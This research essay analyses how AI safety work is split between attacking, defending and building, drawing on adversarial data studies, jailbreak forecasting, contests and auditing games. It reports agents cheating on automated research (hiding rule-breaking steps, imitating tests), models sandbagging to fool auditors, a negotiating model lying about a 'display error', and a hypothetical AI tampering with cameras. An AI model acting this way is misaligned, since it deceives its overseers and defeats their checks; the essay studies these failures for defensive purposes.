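*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with an estimated 604 full-time staff. The estimates are based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The largest categories are miscellaneous research (190 people), interpretability (the study of how models work internally, 122), evaluations (100) and the safety of large language models (82). There is no category for attacking safety techniques. If only the 21 people in AI security count as attackers, they make up 3% of the total. Adding evaluations raises this to 20%, and adding miscellaneous research, which includes work on jailbreaks and robustness, raises it to 51%.

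Each organisation has only one category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic are under interpretability, even though Arb Research names separate teams there for safeguards, red teaming and stress-testing alignment. The laboratory figures may also be too low. Commenters questioned the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one inferred from past revisions that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. If 302 people (50%) were missing, attackers' 20% share could fall to 13% or rise to 47%, depending on how many of the missing people were attackers.

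Arb Research uses much finer categories. It gives staff estimates for more than 60 research agendas, mostly as ranges such as 10 to 50. The lower ends add up to 1,642 people, including at least 500 who work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models' behaviour through training. The total counts some people more than once because the agendas overlap. One paper that stress-tests training against scheming, for instance, appears under both red teaming and evaluations of scheming. The table shows how much the shares depend on the sorting, starting with a version in which only red teams attack, only safeguards staff defend and everyone else builds:

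| Sorting | Attacking | Defending | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 6% | 6% | 88% |
| Evaluations count as attacking | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| Evaluations count as attacking, iterative alignment as defending | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| Evaluations count as attacking, iterative alignment left out | 32% | 9% | 60% |
| As in the row above, with interpretability also left out | 48% | 13% | 39% |

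Any of these versions is defensible. Teams that train models repair known flaws but also develop new methods. Someone might leave out interpretability because much of it is basic science that could help any of the three roles. Evaluations are especially hard to sort. Using one to look for failures in a safeguard is attacking, but devising a new one is building, because an evaluation can itself be a technique for showing whether a system is safe.

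The estimates are also uncertain. Arb Research used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. It left out most work on misuse, so it may have missed many of the people who maintain safeguards against jailbreaks.

Neither headcount has a separate category for defending. Some people counted under safeguards or iterative alignment certainly defend, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. This is a serious gap, because leaving a role almost empty was the most damaging mistake in the flexible model. Judging by the headcounts, neither attacking nor building is likely to be almost empty across the field, but defending could be.

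Funders could shift the split substantially within a few years by choosing which new positions to pay for, without retraining anyone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year, and Arb Research gives a similar figure for the field. That rate would add about 127 people to the 604 in one year. If attackers make up 20% of the existing staff, hiring only attackers that year would raise their share to 34%, and hiring none would lower it to 17%.

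## Experiments that vary attack and feedback

To learn what one more attacker would add, which headcounts can't show, researchers have to vary the amount of attacking, or what happens to the findings, and hold other conditions steady. They have done this with paid online workers and with AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), because both are cheaper than safety researchers and easier to assign at random.

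### Training on attacks or on ordinary examples

A team can add attackers' findings to a model's training data or spend the same effort collecting ordinary examples. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a randomised study. Workers read the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. Some wrote ordinary questions, while others saw a language model's answers as they worked and tried to fool it. The 741 workers wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages for the same base pay, but those in the adversarial groups also earned a bonus for every question the model got wrong, which could double their pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

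Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. For the groups that attacked a model called BERT, they made one training set from successful attacks alone and another from a random sample of everything the attackers wrote. The table shows the share of test questions that BERT answered exactly after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind:

| Training questions | Test written to fool another model | Biomedical test (BioASQ) | Wikipedia test (SQuAD) |
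|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 11.0% | 23.5% | 42.6% |
| Random sample of attackers' questions | 12.4% | 30.3% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 9.1% | 35.1% | 56.4% |

Training on attacks usually helped with other attacks. The gain was larger for a stronger model, RoBERTa, which scored 21.9% on the first test after training on successful attacks and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on 9 of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions.

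The successful attacks made a poor training set because attackers stopped asking what the model already knew. In samples of equal size, only 50 successful attacks were about when something happened, compared with 148 ordinary questions. The random sample included failed attempts, so it covered more kinds of question, and training on it gave better results on all three tests. A builder who sees only successful attacks may get a similarly skewed picture of a technique, so attackers should report their failed attempts as well. The disadvantage of adversarial questions also shrank when Kaushik and colleagues added them to 23,100 existing questions, which suggests using attacks to supplement ordinary training data instead of replacing it.

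The comparison holds the number of training questions fixed but not spending, because attackers could earn bonuses. It also covers only one round of attacks, so attackers never faced a model trained on their earlier questions, as they would in a laboratory that repairs flaws and tests again.

### Attacking a model that keeps changing

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attacks become more useful over time. Over 20 rounds, workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs, and the model had to judge whether each sentence followed from its paragraph. One group worked without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. The test set was about 1,000 separate sentences that experts wrote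 without trying to fool any particular model.

After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Its progress soon levelled off, and by round 20 the model trained on attacks against the updated model was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that that model's accuracy was about 79%. The model trained on attacks against the unchanging model scored between the two.

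The researchers trained the final models on attacks from both groups of attackers. People attacking the unchanging model could keep exploiting the same weaknesses, and they fooled it about as often in the last round as in the first. But people attacking the updated model had to find new weaknesses, and their sentences became more varied and complex. Attackers therefore become more productive when defenders repair flaws quickly and give them the repaired version to attack.

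Each example from the updated-model group cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the attacks better value over the long run, because additional ordinary examples would have added little once accuracy levelled off. In a short project, ordinary examples would have been cheaper and more effective.

The benefit was smaller when Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on the same data. It reached 85.8% with the updated-model attacks and 83.1% with ordinary sentences, a gap about half the original size. On established test sets with other passages, all the methods did about equally well, so twenty rounds of attack had made the model better at reasoning about those ten paragraphs but not noticeably better elsewhere. A safety team could similarly overestimate its progress if it measured only the system its attackers had been studying.

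### Opponents that learn

Language models can now play both sides in such an experiment. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model played simple economic games against six target models. In one game, two players bargain over 100 units. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, and a player who refuses every offer gets zero. With ordinary instructions, the attacking model earned about 20 to 22 units on average.

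Wang and colleagues then searched for better instructions. In each round, a program wrote three variations on each of the most profitable sets of instructions, tried them in games and kept the best four. The program received only the profit as feedback, with no examples of known attacks and no judgement of which messages were deceptive. After up to five rounds, the attacker earned between 39 and 65 units on average, and all six targets made a loss. One tactic was to claim that a display error had swapped the two players' shares, so that a terrible offer looked generous.

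Wang and colleagues then gave each target model the records of its worst games and had it write a short list of rules for itself. They added these rules to its instructions and ran the same attacker again. The target models' average results went from losses of between 2 and 25 units to profits of between 1.6 and 9.3, still less than half of the 20 units that an even bargain would have given them.

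It is hard to tell how much of this improvement required attacking, because no target received rules written by someone who hadn't seen the attacks. A rule such as "never accept less than your costs" would have prevented every loss in the bargaining game, and anyone who understood the game could have written it. The attacks may still have shown why such a rule was necessary. A fair test would give another group of targets general advice that took just as long to prepare.

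The main results also don't show how well the targets would resist an attacker that learns about the new rules. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the improved targets did well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, while a minority needed more rounds of attack and repair, but they give no figures. Until someone measures this, the gains are best read as repairs to known flaws.

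Researchers can also train the attacker and defender together, so that each keeps facing the other's latest version. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Mickel Liu and colleagues that does this through self-play. This could work better than training against a fixed opponent because, as the results with human attackers suggest, an attacker has to find new methods when old ones stop working. But the two models might also adapt only to each other and remain weak against other opponents. Comparing joint training with training against a fixed opponent therefore requires testing both defenders against a separate attacker that neither has faced, and giving both methods the same total computing power.

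### How much attack offsets how much defence

Researchers can roughly compare attack and defence by the computing power each uses. Developers can use more for safeguards or for longer reasoning before the model answers, and adversaries can use more to try different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the adversary's side in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and estimated each request's chance of getting forbidden information from a model. Most had very low chances, but the best request's chance rose predictably as the number of requests grew.

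Let Q(n) be the chance of success for roughly the best of n requests. The pattern they found is

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

where C and β are constants that depend on the model and the kind of request. Suppose the best of 1,000 requests works one time in 10,000, and that −ln Q(n) falls by a fifth whenever n grows tenfold. The best of 10,000 will then work about one time in 1,600, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 360.

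If a defender makes every request ten times less likely to work, an adversary who still wants a request that works one time in 10,000 must search through about 20 times as many requests. An adversary who tries each request only once and needs one success must send about ten times as many. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the extra attack effort needed to offset a given improvement in defence depends on what the adversary wants.

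Anthropic's exchange classifier may have doubled the number of requests an adversary needs per vulnerability, for 50% more computing power. This trade is less favorable to the defender than it looks, because Anthropic has to run the classifier on everybody's requests, while the adversary's extra work is limited to its own.

Jones and colleagues tested adversaries who didn't adapt their requests to the model's replies. Someone who learns from each refusal could improve much faster than the formula predicts, and a safeguard that blocks repeat offenders could slow them down. The formula therefore applies better to large numbers of unsophisticated users than to a skilled attacker.

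They also tried using the pattern to choose between spending a fixed attack budget on Claude 3.5 Haiku and spending it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they treated as 10 to 100 times as expensive. After seeing 100 to 1,000 requests from each model, they forecast which would find the better attack with the whole budget. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

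A manager who assigns people after a short trial may find something similar. Small trials often won't show which of two close options is better, but choosing the worse one does little harm. The trials are more reliable when one option is much better. This is encouraging for choices within one role, but the results of attacking, defending and building are harder to compare than the results of two attack models.

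### Whether checking crowds out exploration

In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 copies of the same AI agent an open research task: searching a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals) for the one that would store methane best. Each agent had a week, 1,610 hours of processor time, 32 million tokens and $280. Kim randomly assigned eight agents to follow seven enforced checks, including re-running the final calculation and submitting to random audits. The other eight received the same scientific advice without enforcement.

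Kim counted several kinds of checking and exploration in the agents' final reports:

| Behaviour | Checked agents | Unchecked agents |
|---|---|---|
| All checking acts | 19 | 9 |
| Checking acts other than the required re-run | 11 | 8 |
| Exploratory acts | 10 | 17 |

The difference in total checking was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the re-run that the rules required. Enforcing some checks did little to make agents check their work in other ways.

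The difference in exploration fits the idea that checking uses up time and money that agents would otherwise spend on new ideas. Money was tight, since 12 of the 16 agents stopped because they reached the spending limit. But the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). It also depends on what counts as exploration. Three of the seven acts that make up the difference were advance estimates of computing costs, which many people would call planning. Without that category, the count is 9 for the checked agents and 13 for the unchecked agents. The unchecked agents also built 2,207 modified structures, compared with 46 for the checked agents, but one agent built most of them.

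If the true difference in exploration is as large as Kim observed, a new experiment would need roughly 20 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. That estimate treats each act as independent, so the number needed could be higher.

Kim found no sign that the checks improved the agents' conclusions. Fifteen of the 16 agents wrongly named the same material as the best. Whoever prepared the database had removed charged particles from that material's structure along with the solvent, and the space they left looked like room for methane. The remaining agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined that entry. All eight checked agents reproduced their main result and only one unchecked agent did, but reproducing a calculation can't reveal that its input is wrong.

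At least ten agents noticed oddities in the material, such as its very low density or exposed copper atoms, and treated them as reasons for its excellent performance. One checked agent worked out that nothing in the file balanced the structure's electric charge, then assumed that the missing particles were there.

Kim's result is a reason to be wary of adding attackers who think alike. Any three of the agents had a 98% chance of including at least one that reported the best genuine material, but a majority of the three would always have picked the faulty material. Adding copies made them less likely to miss a candidate but didn't correct an error they all shared. For a safety team, an attacker who questions what the technique is supposed to measure may be more useful than several who repeat the same tests. Because the checks addressed the wrong problem, the experiment can't show whether better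 checks would have been worth the lost exploration.

### Automated safety researchers

If agents can do some safety research, a laboratory can move people to the work that agents do less well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents can do such research on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

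For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to plan its next attempt. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could read one another's code and results, so good ideas spread quickly.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five safety tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model starts at 60% and reaches 80%, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which a low score on one test pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps gives a combined score of about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's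 general abilities.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one safety test to improve on, their methods didn't generalise. This fits the question-answering results, where training on a narrow set of attacks helped mainly against similar attacks.

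For comparison, 28 human safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

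This makes the humans look worse than they were. The 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure averages the best result from each of several runs. Anthropic says that the agents' best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. If both figures use the same measure, that proposal must have closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

Chen and colleagues warn against directly comparing the agents' results with the humans', because the agents could learn from their scores and the humans couldn't. They also note that the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best would appear to be about 8 points better than it was. A fairer experiment would give human researchers the same feedback from scores, the same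 number of attempts and the same test on fresh data.

Each agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, but five agents running for 48 hours cost up to $960, not far below the $1,200 for a person's eight hours. The $4 also leaves out the computers that train the models and the people who prepared and validated the tests. The agents' advantage is therefore partly that they can try many ideas and keep the best, which a human team could also do with more time and computing power.

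Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. But both groups of agents had read the same research, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try, so the experiment doesn't show that human ideas are useless in general.

### Which role becomes cheaper

The work in this experiment is mostly defending. The agents looked for ways to fix failures that someone had already found and built tests for. They relied heavily on known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that repairs known failures, including political bias and some jailbreaks, with little human help.

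In the earlier fixed-proportions example, making defenders ten times as productive changes the best split from 20 builders, 10 attackers and 30 defenders to about 36 builders, 18 attackers and 5 or 6 defenders. In the flexible model, the best split wouldn't change.

However, the agents did only part of a defender's job. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the repairs last, because Anthropic didn't test them after extensive further training on other tasks. Easier repairs could even increase the work of checking old flaws, because a laboratory would have more repairs to maintain.

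Building may also come to require less human effort. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at devising ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This is an open research problem, but the agents could run experiments and learn from the results. Wang and colleagues' attacker also improved automatically because each game gave it a profit figure. Automation therefore seems to depend less on whether the work is attacking, defending or building than on whether it has a score that an agent can improve.

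That leaves people to find failures nobody has measured, which is attacking, and to turn them into reliable tests, which can be building. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

Automated research also has to be checked for cheating. A monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 agent runs, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases because the current model's reasoning tends to reveal such attempts, but warns that future models' reasoning might not. A laboratory that automates repair without checking the agents could end up with techniques that score well but don't work.

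### From models and agents to human teams

These experiments provide little evidence about how many defenders a human team needs, because repair takes almost no labour in most of them. Kaushik and colleagues retrained a model on whatever the attackers wrote, as did Wallace and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' targets wrote their own rules. In a laboratory, people may need weeks to understand an attack, design a repair and check that it doesn't block harmless requests.

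Feedback is also faster in these experiments than it is between people. Wallace and colleagues completed a round in about a day. Builders of a new safeguard may need months to apply what they learn, so a laboratory might complete only the early rounds, and in the experiments early attacks were less useful than ordinary examples.

The results about narrow evidence probably apply better to human researchers. People whose pay or reputation depends on successful attacks also have reason to concentrate on whatever works, and people who use the same data can all be misled by its errors. Human attackers differ from one another more than 16 copies of one model do, so they may be less likely to all make the same mistake. But a team whose members trained at the same laboratory and use the same tests still has some of this weakness.

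Agents could at least make a direct experiment on the split affordable. Researchers could give teams of six agents the same safety problem and budget, and randomly assign eight teams to each of three splits between attacking, defending and building. At Kim's limit of $280 per agent, the agents would cost about $40,000, less than Kaushik and colleagues' study of question answering. Attackers from outside the teams would then test the finished techniques. With so few teams, the experiment could detect only large differences, and the best split for agents might not suit people. But it could show whether feedback shifts the best split in the direction the models predict.

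## Contests and re-tests with separate teams

In the experiments above, the same researchers arranged both the attack and the defence. Contests and re-tests assign the two to separate teams that each want to win. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, argue that this imitates real security much better than having a defence's developers test it themselves, because the developers can't foresee every attack. They add that surviving a contest is less conclusive than a mathematical proof.

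### The 2017 contest

Kurakin and colleagues ran their contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Some entrants submitted programs that altered photographs slightly to make an image classifier mislabel them. Others submitted classifiers meant to label the altered photographs correctly. Entrants had from early July to 1 October, with three optional practice rounds, and the final drew 156 attack entries and 107 defence entries. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 unseen images, gave the altered images to every defence, and ranked the defences by average accuracy.

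| Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 4th place | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline (56th) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The ranking suits someone who faces an average attack, but an adversary can try several and keep the best. The most damaging attack on the winning defence made it mislabel 88% of the images, while no attack made the defence in 24th place mislabel more than 46%.

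A few outside attackers could easily have missed the winner's weakness. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards its average, and that it mislabelled about 34,000 images across them. The most damaging attack caused about 4,400 of those errors, so at most seven attacks can have caused that many. A test using ten of the 145 attacks, chosen at random, would have had at most a 40% chance of including one that damaging. Skilled attackers don't choose at random, but the example shows why a safeguard may need attackers who work in different ways.

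Even the worst-case figures may overstate how robust the defences were. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes the model that the organisers used as a baseline, notes that the attacks were non-interactive. An attacker therefore couldn't test an attack on a particular defence and adjust it based on the result.

The contest drew about 1.5 attack entries for every defence entry, but this ratio is weak evidence for how best to divide researchers. Entrants chose their own side, two of the three tracks were for attacks, and nobody counted the hours behind each entry. A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks, which suggests that the skills needed to attack and to build overlap, though this is only one team.

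### Re-tests of published defences

In a re-test, attackers get a finished defence and can design an adaptive attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven of them failed. Other researchers re-tested more image defences in 2020 and also broke most of them. An October 2025 re-test of defences for language models had a similar outcome.

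Nine defences are a small sample. If they were randomly selected from similar papers, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Even at 40%, it would be unwise to rely on a defence that only its authors have tested.

Such failure rates make independent attackers easy to justify. In the earlier example of 100 researchers who build or attack, attackers were worth having only if a failure did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a success did good. If two in nine techniques work instead of nine in ten, that threshold falls to about 0.06. The example assumes that attackers are perfect and that people would otherwise use the failed techniques, though the second assumption was probably untrue of many academic defences. Still, a laboratory would do better without independent attackers only if these assumptions were badly wrong.

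The re-tests don't show how many attackers are enough. Only three attack techniques were needed to produce the seven failures in 2018, because several defences had the same kind of weakness. A few attackers can test many safety techniques when builders repeat one another's mistakes. Once builders learn to avoid these mistakes, each safety technique may need its own attack, so the field would need more attackers per builder.

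A re-test also gives defenders no chance to repair a broken defence before the result counts, so the seven failures in nine were failures of first versions. A few weeks of repair might have saved some of those defences, or the repaired versions might have failed too. A laboratory deciding how many defenders to employ would need to know which.

Re-tests may also help explain why defences are harder to publish than attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the many broken defences made researchers sceptical of new ones.

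### Auditing games

A team can attack an audit by producing models that the auditors will misjudge. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had one team train a model with a hidden objective and four other teams investigate it. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a second game, inspired by the first, at UK AISI with partners from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

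Three or four attackers prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless. The harmless models were there to penalise auditors who suspected everything. Marks and colleagues' game had no such models. Three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They judged only one of the five correctly, catching one sandbagging model but clearing the other and accusing all three harmless ones.

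The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They corrected two of their mistakes but became unsure about the one model they had judged correctly. They finished with two right out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The auditors had done much better in an earlier practice game, in which the attackers made only a token effort to deceive. In 40 person-hours, the auditors' methods mostly worked, though they missed one of the two sandbagging models. If Taylor and colleagues had stopped there, the half-hearted attack would clearly have misled them into thinking much better of those methods. The attackers' extra effort in the later game may not explain the whole difference, because the two games used different models.

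The auditors' score also depended on how much time they had, and they didn't manage to apply their most effective method to every model. Later analysis suggests that doing so would have exposed the second sandbagging model and cleared another harmless one, raising their score to four out of five. Taylor and colleagues warn that success in hindsight is weak evidence of what a team would have achieved under the original conditions. With only one team of auditors, it is also hard to tell whether a technique is weak or the team used it badly. Marks and colleagues made this easier by using four teams, which shows how much results vary between teams facing the same model.

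Neither game can show whether the two sides were the right size. Taylor and colleagues gave each side the same number of people, and nobody ran the game again with more attackers or fewer auditors.

### Contests with several rounds

Encryption has the longest record of organised attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses encryption standards through public contests. Designers publish their proposals, cryptanalysts (people who look for ways to break encryption) attack them, and NIST drops the weaker ones before the next round.

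NIST announced its contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1997. Route Fifty's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001) reports that 15 of the 21 submissions met the minimum requirements. Those 15 came from 50 cryptographers, according to the web page *Cryptographic competitions*. At a conference in August 1998, audience members broke one proposal in about five minutes. Public comment continued until May 1999, and NIST then chose five finalists. After further public analysis, NIST proposed one of them, Rijndael, as the standard (NIST, 2001).

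Contests like this change the split between designers and attackers as they go on. When NIST cuts 15 candidates to five, each remaining candidate gets three times as much attention from the same number of cryptanalysts. The designers of the eliminated candidates also have time to attack the others, and in a later contest NIST asked eliminated designers to do so. A laboratory could copy this by having several small teams build rival safeguards and then asking the losing teams to attack the winner. The losing teams would already understand the problem and have no stake in the winner's success.

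That later contest was for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed the 69 proposals that NIST published in 2017. He counted a proposal as broken if the smallest version of the original design was known to be easier to break than a standard form of AES. Cryptanalysts broke 20 of the 69, or 29%, in the first round, which lasted just over a year. This is close to an estimate from the AES contest of about a one-in-three chance of a break within 12 months.

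Bernstein reported that 48% of the 69 proposals were broken by late 2023, including 25% of those that had survived the first round. That is an average of about 6% of the survivors a year, far below the first-round rate. The weakest designs were broken early, but cryptanalysts had also stopped paying much attention to some of the others, so the lower rate doesn't show that the survivors were sound. Of the proposals NIST selected for the second round, 36% were broken by 2023. This figure may make NIST's choices look worse than they were, because Bernstein ignored later repairs.

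Several rounds of attack can miss a serious flaw. NIST kept a design called SIKE under consideration after three rounds, and cryptanalysts broke it a few weeks later. Bernstein (2020) points out that the public didn't notice a mistake about how Rijndael runs on real computers until years after Rijndael had become the standard. If experts with a strong incentive to find flaws can overlook them for years, a laboratory shouldn't disband its attackers once a safeguard has passed its tests.

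### Eliminating designs or repairing them

The encryption contests also let designers use what the attackers find. In a current contest for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, nine candidates advanced after 18 months of evaluation. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, their designers may submit updated specifications. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* says five others dropped out in May 2026 because of security flaws or uncompetitive performance.

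Letting designers respond affects how many people a field needs in each role. Suppose the field wants three sound designs, and half of all new designs have a serious flaw. Building each design takes ten months of work, and attacking it thoroughly takes two. If a flaw eliminates a design, the field needs six designs on average, which takes 60 months of building and 12 of attacking.

Now suppose that designers spend two months repairing each flawed design, that 60% of the repairs work, and that attackers test every repaired design again. Four designs in five eventually pass, so 3.75 are enough on average:

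| What happens to a flawed design | Building | Attacking | Defending | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 60 (83%) | 12 (17%) | 0 | 72 |
| One attempt at repair | 37.5 (71%) | 11.25 (21%) | 3.75 (7%) | 52.5 |

The total falls by about a quarter. Attackers do slightly less work but make up a larger share of the pool, because researchers build fewer designs that get thrown away. The advantage disappears if repairs rarely work or take almost as much work as a new design.

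The 2017 contest offers weak evidence that designers learn between rounds. Kurakin and colleagues report that the best entries kept improving on the baselines from one round to the next. But attacks improved as well as defences, and the contest had no comparison group that went without results, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from extra time.

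### Prices for finding and repairing flaws

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 assigned explicit values to finding and repairing software flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked teams to build AI systems that could do both in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how a semifinal reduced 42 entrants to seven. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scored programs contained 63 known flaws, most of them planted.

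Proving that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points, and repairing one earned up to 6. Teams could also earn up to 7 points for correctly linking related findings, such as a flaw and its repair, or lose up to 7 for linking them wrongly. The organisers based these point values on how much time each submission would save or waste for the software's developers.

The best split between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly each role works as well as on the points, so scoring a repair three times as high as a flaw doesn't by itself mean that a team should have three defenders for every attacker. Leaving aside the points for links, another hour of finding flaws earns more than another hour of repairing them if it would produce more than three flaws for each repair the other hour would produce.

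The results show how much a team could lose by doing only half the job:

| Team | Finding | Repairing | Linking | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (1st) | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits (2nd) | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (6th) | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 105.0 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned almost as many points for finding flaws as the winner, but it lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its submission software. It finished with about a quarter of the winner's score. This fits the view that attacking and defending are complements, though the organisers had built that view into the scoring.

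Copying the winner's division of work would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, since several systems crashed or stopped working partway through. They estimate that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Scoring rules can also produce odd rankings. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge who simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded it would have come third.

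In the semifinal, a team got credit for a repair only if it had also found the flaw, which penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The organisers changed this rule for the final and judged each repair against the flaws that all the teams had proved. A laboratory can penalise repair specialists in the same way by rewarding people only for repairing flaws they found themselves.

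Repairing flaws seems to have been harder than finding them. Besides the planted flaws, the seven systems found 25 previously unknown ones but repaired only 12 of them, even though repairs were worth more.

Many apparently successful repairs were also wrong. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave the known flaws to two AI coding agents. The agents produced 110 repairs that passed every automatic test, but experts who read them judged 46 faulty. Some hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, but 16% and 21% of their repairs were still incorrect.

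The agents' repairs cost about $340 in model fees, and the experts spent two person-weeks checking them. If a person-week is 40 hours, the experts caught a faulty repair roughly every 1.7 hours. A laboratory that automates its repairs may therefore need fewer people to write them but more to look for ways they fail.

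## How research organisations divide the work

Unlike contestants, whose roles are set by the rules, research organisations have to decide for themselves who attacks and how the attackers' findings will reach the people who build. Some have one person alternate between the roles, some keep a separate in-house team of attackers, and some bring in outsiders.

### One person in both roles

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on training AI systems to be helpful and honest. Its founder, Paul Christiano, describes what became known as the builder-breaker method in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between proposing a way to train an AI and telling a plausible story about how it would lead to "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal.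 He would implement a proposal only once it was precise and he still couldn't find a way it would fail.

The main attraction is speed, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. An algorithm that avoids every failure researchers can imagine should also work whatever future AI systems are like. Christiano put the chance of finding one that seems to do this at 25–50%. If he failed, he expected at least to identify simple cases in which misalignment looks unavoidable.

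His examples show how each attack leads to the next proposal. Suppose an AI predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan and chooses the plan whose predicted video people like best. It could choose a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras so that they show a pleasant but false scene. A natural fix is to give the people AI assistants that point out what they have missed. But the AI's model of the world may be too complicated for the assistants to understand, in which case nobody can find out what is happening off camera.

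A third proposal, imitative generalization, addresses this by searching only among models of the world that a person can understand with help. The person uses the model to predict the video, and should also be able to tell from it whether the cameras show the truth. Christiano's counterexample is a model that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video off the simulation. Extra facts about which atoms make up a camera or a hacker would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out.

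He then challenged his own counterexample, arguing that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. But the problem returned when he replaced the simulated atoms with a less detailed model that people would still find alien. He concluded that this failure could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

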